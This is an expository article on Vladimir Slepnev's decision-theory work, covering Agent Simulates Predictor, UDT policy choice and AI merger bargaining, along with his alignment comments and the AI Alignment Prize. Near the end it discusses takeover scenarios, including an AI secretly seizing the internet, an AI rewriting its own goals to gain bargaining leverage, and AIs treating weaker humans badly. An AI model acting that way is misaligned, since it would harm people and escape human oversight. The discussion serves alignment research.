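In 2015 orthonormal tried both ways of dividing the abilities in *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*. One side uses Peano arithmetic with no limit on proof length, while the other uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, but only proofs up to a fixed length. ZFC is stronger and proves that Peano arithmetic is sound. The agent looks for a proof that some action leads to $1,001,000, then to $1,000,000, then to $1,000, then to nothing, and takes the action from the first proof it finds.

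Suppose the agent searches for proofs in ZFC and the predictor searches in Peano arithmetic. ZFC proves that if the predictor finds a proof that the agent takes one box, the agent does take one box. It also proves the converse, because the agent's program halts and its run can be verified in Peano arithmetic. So the agent can prove that the closed box is full exactly when it takes one box. It finds no proof that any action leads to $1,001,000, but it finds a proof that taking one box leads to $1,000,000. It takes one box, the predictor proves this, and the agent gets the million.

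With the systems swapped, the agent uses Peano arithmetic and the predictor uses ZFC. The agent can follow the predictor's run and prove what is in the closed box. If the box is full, the agent proves that taking both boxes leads to $1,001,000, so it takes both. If the box is empty, the best result it can prove is $1,000 for taking both, so it still takes both. The predictor finds a short proof of this in ZFC and leaves the box empty, so the agent gets $1,000.

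The agent in the swapped version has no proof that the predictor's system is consistent. One commenter thought that taking both boxes might be right, since the agent has no reason to trust the prediction. The commenter still worried that the agent proves that taking one box leads to $0 and doesn't prove that it leads to $1,000,000.

Soares and Fallenstein took a related game from Slepnev's 2011 post. A human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets that many dollars they wrote down, and otherwise both get nothing. The agent can simulate the human completely. The human knows little about UDT except that it predicts very well, reasons that the agent will foresee a 9 and settle for 1, and so writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1, the most it can now get, so the human gets $9 and the agent gets only $1 despite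 being the better predictor.

Slepnev later showed in *UDT as a Nash equilibrium* that if all players have the same utility function, they get the highest possible expected utility when they all use UDT, and no player gains by switching alone. This result doesn't apply to the number game, because each player wants a different split.

### Is the problem unfair?

LessWrong's index page *Agent Simulates Predictor* lists eight posts about ASP. The title of the newest, from January 2019, is a question about whether ASP is a "fair" problem.

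Some problems are clearly unfair. Barasz and colleagues pointed out that no program can do best against every opponent, because an opponent could cooperate with every program except that one. The predictor in ASP is less arbitrary, since it pays based on the action it predicts, not on the agent's code. But an agent that can simulate the predictor can also do the opposite of whatever it predicts, so no predictor of this kind can be right about every agent.

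Calling ASP unfair doesn't defend the proof-based agent, because orthonormal's swapped version passes Slepnev's test of fairness. Peano arithmetic proves that one box leads to $0 and that two boxes lead to $1,000, so each action provably has an outcome, and the agent picks the better one. The guarantee holds, but it covers only outcomes that the agent can prove, which don't include getting the $1 million.

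### Deciding early

Another reply is that the agent should decide before it works out the prediction. Timing also matters in the ordinary Newcomb's problem. According to *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026), the problem separates causal from evidential decision theory only if you have ample time to think after the predictor has set up the boxes, because thinking before then might influence the prediction.

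In ASP, it matters how far the agent has reasoned, not what time it is. A reader of the 2011 post suggested that the agent could prove that relying on any proof longer than N leads to $1,000 at most, and then rely on a shorter proof that leads to the million. Another reply said that the harm comes from using the long proof, not from finding it, so an agent could find it and ignore it. But the existing theory had no way to make the agent do so. Slepnev wanted a decision theory that would do such things automatically when the situation called for it, and said the one in the formal model didn't.

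### Choosing a policy

UDT is supposed to choose policies, so perhaps the agent should choose a rule for responding to predictions instead of a single action. Slepnev's *Single player extensive-form games as a model of UDT* (2014) gives a simple model of policy choice, in which a decision problem is a tree. Play starts at the root and ends at a leaf, which has a utility. Chance picks the branch at some nodes and the player picks at others. The player's nodes are grouped into "information sets", which are sets of nodes that the player can't tell apart. The solution is the strategy with the highest expected utility over the whole tree.

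In the absent-minded driver problem, for example, a driver on a road with two identical exits can't remember, at either one, whether it is the first or the second. In the usual version, leaving at the first exit is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and missing both is worth 1. If the driver goes on with probability p at each exit, the expected utility is 4p(1 − p) + p², which is highest at p = 2/3. This calculation assumes that the driver makes a fresh random choice at each exit. Scott Garrabrant pointed out that standard game theory instead lets the player randomize once, over plans for the whole game, and Slepnev added the assumption to the post.

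Counterfactual mugging fits the model if the tree includes a node for Omega's simulation of the player. But Slepnev wrote that ASP doesn't fit, "because logical uncertainty is the whole point of ASP". Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from facts you already have.

A commenter called lackofcheese drew a tree for ASP anyway. The agent learns the prediction before choosing, so it has two information sets and four policies. Two of those policies make the prediction hard to determine, so lackofcheese used x and y for the probabilities that the predictor predicts one-boxing under them.

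| Policy | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Take one box whatever the prediction | $1,000,000 |
| Take two boxes whatever the prediction | $1,000 |
| Do what the predictor foresaw | 1,000,000x + 1,000(1 − x) |
| Do the opposite | 1,001,000y |

Always taking one box is the best policy unless y is greater than 1000/1001. Lackofcheese suggested that x and y are both 0 in the usual reading of ASP, and said that simulating the predictor is no different from seeing through the boxes.

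Slepnev liked the comparison with transparent boxes and thought it might be a good way to restate ASP, but he still wanted to tackle logical uncertainty directly rather than leave it "unspecified behind diagrams". Lackofcheese agreed that a tree's solution is uncontroversial only after some theory has settled how to draw the tree. This tree makes the prediction depend on the policy, which is what the agent in ASP fails to prove. Lackofcheese also proposed a predictor modelled on FairBot, which fills the closed box only if it finds a proof that the agent takes one box. Slepnev replied that the UDT agent would still take both boxes, unless it too looked only for proofs in one direction.

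Choosing among policies doesn't help a proof-based agent that has already worked out the prediction. It can prove that the closed box is empty, and therefore that every policy of taking only that box yields nothing. The version of UDT that Soares and Fallenstein describe chooses among policies and still writes 1 in the number game.

The agent would have to choose its policy before it had reasoned that far. Demski proposed this in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), in which the agent spends a small, fixed amount of time choosing a policy before thinking further. The choice is only as good as the agent's early guesses, and logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to statements not yet proved or refuted, guarantees almost nothing about guesses made after so little thought.

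## Later comments on AI alignment

Slepnev's later arguments are mostly short comments on other people's posts. Two of them stay close to decision theory.

### Learning what people value

An agent that settles its policy early has to rely on the beliefs it started with. Demski argued in *In defense of open-minded UDT* that this can stop a UDT agent from learning. To find out which world it is in, an agent must begin by taking many possible worlds seriously. But suppose it gives a 50% probability to "Lizard World", where lizards richly reward anyone whose policy is to act on what they have observed, as most decision theories advise. Even if it is actually on Earth, the agent would then refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging, because a policy of paying would lose the reward in Lizard World.

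Demski then applied this to AI. Suppose the designers have narrowed the human prior down to two candidates, and only a superintelligent AI can work out which one is right. If the wrong candidate is bad enough, an AI that keeps giving both equal weight could cause a catastrophe. Demski concluded that the AI should update on which candidate is right.

Slepnev didn't see why it would need to, and gave an example. One envelope contains $100, and opening the other loses $10,000. Under the AI's prior, the result of a long computation determines which envelope has the $100. If the AI has time, it runs the computation and gains $100. If it doesn't, opening an envelope at random is worth ½ × 100 − ½ × 10,000 = −$4,950 on average, so it leaves both closed. The AI never revises its prior; its policy makes the choice depend on the result of the computation.

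Demski restated the example in terms of values. An AI gives equal probability to a world where only puppies have value and a world where only rainbows do. Filling the first world with puppies is worth 90, and filling the second with rainbows, which are easier to make, is worth 100. The AI can observe which world it is in. Demski agreed that UDT handles this case well, but he did not think it handles a second case well, in which each value applies to both worlds. If only puppies matter, for example, puppies in the rainbow world count too.

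| Policy | Each value applies in its own world | Each value applies in both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make what the AI's own world values | 95 | 95 |
| Make what the other world values | 0 | 95 |

In the second case the AI makes rainbows whatever it observes. Demski called such values "nosy neighbors". Slepnev asked when they would make sense, since they seemed to mean valuing paperclips "even in the world where I value staples". Demski replied that a utility function could place value on mathematical facts, some of which describe what happens in other possible worlds, and that a broad prior contains a lot of nonsense that is hard to rule out without learning. The envelope example therefore answers Demski only if the designers can keep the prior from giving much weight to nosy values.

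Another reader doubted that lizard worlds would have much effect, because worlds that punish an action might balance those that reward it. Demski admitted overstating the point, but didn't expect the effects to cancel out completely. Someone else proposed that agents stick to their priors about physics but learn about logic. That would work for the envelope problem, where the only unknown is the result of a computation.

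### How two AIs would merge

The second argument is a reply to a post on "coalitional agency" that questions whether expected utility maximization is the right ideal for agents. In the post's example, Alice and Bob, who each value cake in proportion to how much they get, merge into one agent that maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities. Whoever's utility has more weight gets all the cake. If the weights are equal, the merged agent doesn't care who gets it.

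Slepnev replied that two AIs would want their merger to put them on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes where neither can do better unless the other does worse. If a merger fell short of the frontier, another merger would be better for both. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) uses the same standard for the policy of a jointly owned AI. The two AIs must bargain over which point on the frontier to choose, but Slepnev argued that an expected utility maximizer can reach any of these points, sometimes by using a coin toss.

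Suppose two AIs share a cake and each one's utility is the square root of its share, so extra cake matters less the more it has. If they throw half away and split the rest, each gets √¼ = 0.5, which is below the frontier because splitting the whole cake gives each √½, or about 0.71. A merged agent that maximizes the sum of their utilities chooses that equal split. If the first AI bargains for twice the weight, the merged agent maximizes 2√x + √(1 − x), where x is the first AI's share. The best x is 0.8, which gives the two AIs utilities of about 0.89 and 0.45. Because the frontier is a smooth curve, other weights lead to other points on it, and these AIs don't need a coin.

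For Alice and Bob, whatever one gains the other loses, so the frontier is a straight line and no choice of weights singles out the equal split. Slepnev's solution is a merged AI that tosses a coin and then works for the winner forever, which gives each half the cake on average. He expected realistic AIs to have more complex preferences and a curved frontier.

A commenter in another thread pointed out that an outcome can maximize a weighted sum without anyone having used that sum to reach it. Nash bargaining, for instance, maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. Its result is on the Pareto frontier, but the weights that would produce it are known only afterwards.

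The coalitional agency post's author had a more practical objection. A married couple might reach the frontier if one spouse made every decision and took full account of the other's wishes, but few people would trust a spouse with that much power. Countries put up with the inefficiency of democracy for the same reason. After the discussion, the author added to the post that whoever loses the coin toss has a strong incentive to back out.

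Another commenter proposed a way around the trust problem, based on an idea of Tim Freeman's. An AI can prove what code it runs by letting the other AI help monitor the construction of its replacement, then handing its resources to the replacement and shutting down. The author replied that this works only if the code states the AI's goals explicitly, which a neural network's code doesn't. An AI might also rebuild itself to care more about cake to get a better deal. Slepnev's argument is strongest for AIs that can check each other's goals and enforce the merger. AIs that can't may have no safe way to achieve the gains shown by the frontier.

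### Near-misses

In one comment, Slepnev described alignment as a tiny target surrounded by a region of "almost-alignment", where an AI has learned enough about human values to keep people alive but shuts them out of something important. Human values have many parts, and Slepnev thought that losing even one or two could make life bad. Slepnev was answering someone who seemed to think that an AI aligned well enough to keep people alive would probably get most of the rest right. One reader replied that typical failed attempts at alignment look different.

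Another of Slepnev's comments suggests something a near-miss might leave out. People may partly value that their actions matter, and those actions would matter much less once an AI could provide everything. At first he had no idea how to deal with this, even with Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", the proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. In a later edit, he proposed solving the problem by having the AI look for the best action for an AI to take rather than the best world to build. If it found that people strongly prefer to be left with their own problems, it would shut down or find another way to keep them from relying on AI for everything.

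### From imitation to planning

Slepnev once hoped that AIs that optimize the real world would be too slow to train, so that people would live for a while with imitators that grew more capable but stayed docile. Slepnev later gave up this hope because, if an AI can imitate a conversation between people, someone might use it to make plans as quickly as a committee of ten smart humans could, even though each step would still be imitation.

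Slepnev accepted that once AIs can make good plans for the real world, somebody will run one unsafely. But Yudkowsky also seemed to claim that there is no easy way to run one safely, and Slepnev asked readers to explain why. One reader replied that if you asked an AI to design nanobots, the design might be a booby trap. You would first have to know that the AI was really trying to do what you asked, which is the alignment problem again. Another said that an AI limited to narrow, well-understood requests would probably be too weak to make the world safe from other AIs, and that a request big enough to do that would involve many complicated human values.

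### Rewards in training

In one post, the author traced people's taste for ice cream to the step where eating it activates their reward circuits. Without that reward, they wouldn't become keener on it. The author's lesson for AI was not to reward bad actions, though this is admittedly hard when the reward function is itself learned.

Slepnev thought that a mistake here undermined the whole post. Evolution never trained people on ice cream, because there wasn't any, but people found it anyway. In the same way, an AI that never gets a reward for a bad action in training may find one later, in a quite different world. The author counted the rewards a person gets during life as training, while Slepnev counted the evolution that built the reward circuits. Slepnev's objection is hard to avoid for an AI whose training ends before people use it, since the designers can't withhold rewards for actions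 that never came up in training.

Slepnev was more hopeful in another discussion, which began with the danger that an AI rewarded for competent answers will stay competent after people stop understanding what it says. Slepnev agreed, but suggested that an AI rewarded for aligned answers might stay aligned in the same way. One commenter agreed that alignment has a fairly simple core, but said it is less simple than competence because some facts about human values have to be built in.

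After more thought, Slepnev became more pessimistic, concluding that messy rewards might produce rough alignment that works while an AI is weak compared with its teachers but leads to something strange once the AI is powerful. He saw the same pattern in people, who use their power over nature to pursue pleasures that evolution didn't select for, and in individuals whom power corrupts.

### Treatment of weaker groups

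Slepnev argued that even an AI that learned human morality perfectly might be dangerous. He made this argument in a discussion of how people learn "don't steal" rather than "don't get caught". He thought that people refrain from stealing mostly because society enforces the rule. Where it enforces no such rule, as with farmed animals or weaker countries, people often behave badly. Humans will be weaker than AIs, he argued, so AIs that behave as people do toward weaker groups will treat humans badly. Slepnev added that AIs don't even get a moral upbringing. Companies train them for profit and add only a thin layer of morality about not saying rude things.

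Other commenters gave some reason to doubt that enforcement matters so much. One had told a dog to do something without knowing that its owner, who was abroad, had forbidden it. The dog was miserable, although nobody was going to punish it. The same person's cat stole food whenever nobody was watching and seemed proud of it. This suggests that whether a learner internalizes a rule depends partly on the kind of creature it is, and an AI might be more like the dog. Another commenter thought that law and order would work for AIs no more powerful than people, but noted that societies have never been good at aligning their largest institutions.

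### Companies that obey the law

For several years, Slepnev's main worry was that AI would concentrate wealth and power without anyone breaking the law. AI companies could follow the rules of the market, and lobby to change them, until most people lacked the resources to survive. Slepnev counted this as "doom" too, and an AI that does exactly what its owner wants would not prevent it.

Slepnev also worried that powerful people shape what others value, citing leaders who stir up aggressive nationalism and employers who persuade people to care about career success for its own sake. When someone argued that companies should handle existential risk because governments consider nothing beyond their borders and terms of office, Slepnev replied that companies care only about the next quarter's profit. Slepnev was wary of plans to build a safe system out of many well-behaved AIs, because a bureaucracy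 made of well-behaved members doesn't necessarily behave well.

In an earlier comment, Slepnev described a much faster disaster. He expected an AI takeover to begin with the AI secretly seizing the internet in the first hours, rather than with a war, because its most urgent rivals would be other AIs that might have emerged at about the same time.

### The AI Alignment Prize

In November 2017, Slepnev and Zvi Mowshowitz started a prize for new ideas on how to give smarter-than-human AI the same goals as humanity. *Announcing the AI Alignment Prize* (Mowshowitz and Slepnev, 2017) offered $5,000 from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who also made the final decision on the winners. Entries could be any length, and blog posts counted.

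| Round | Entries | Total | Winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, to December 2017 | over 40 | $15,000 | Scott Garrabrant ($5,000); Tobias Baumann, Vanessa Kosoy, John Maxwell, Alex Mennen and Caspar Oesterheld ($2,000 each) |
| 2, to April 2018 | 37 | $15,000 | Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter ($5,000); Garrabrant ($4,000); Stuart Armstrong ($3,000); Kosoy ($2,000); Alex Zhu ($1,000) |
| 3, to June 2018 | 12 | $10,000 | Kosoy ($7,500); a second prize for work on limiting an AI's side effects ($2,500) |
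| 4, to December 2018 | 10 | $20,000 | Alexander Turner ($7,500); Demski and Garrabrant ($7,500); Ryan Carey and Wei Dai ($2,500 each) |

LessWrong's *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize* gives the total as $50,000, but the four rounds add up to $60,000.

Some of the prize money clearly led to new work. In the comments on *Announcement* (Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano, 2018), which reported the first results, Garrabrant said the winning post had sat in a drafts folder for months, about a fifth written, and probably wouldn't have been finished without the prize. Kosoy later said much the same about the essay that won the third round.

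When Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) gave the second round's top prize to a 67-page paper, a reader objected that work on it had begun before the round. One reply was that a rule against such papers would push every entrant to claim they would not have done the work without the prize.

Slepnev suggested ending the prize after the fourth round, and the others agreed. In the discussion of the results, which he and Mowshowitz published in *Announcement*, Slepnev explained that the first rounds had drawn people because they were new, and that running a project that didn't grow wasn't fun. One entrant guessed that others were discouraged because the winners' work looked too polished to compete with. Another reader had lost interest because the money seemed to go mostly to people who would have done the research anyway.

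These comments changed Slepnev's mind about rewarding the best work. Slepnev now thought that beginners need gradual rewards, so a flat subsidy for studying and mentoring might be better than a competition. Others warned that experienced researchers already had little time to mentor, and that money probably wouldn't fix this.

Slepnev later wrote that the prize itself hadn't mattered much, and that contact between newcomers and experienced researchers was a big part of what drove it. One entrant had said that thoughtful comments could be almost more rewarding than money, and others had asked for feedback on entries that didn't win. Slepnev advised someone thinking of starting an organization to combine teaching with research, on the model of Moscow's Independent University. Slepnev had taken free evening classes there with well-known mathematicians, who seemed to like having students to talk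 to about their work.
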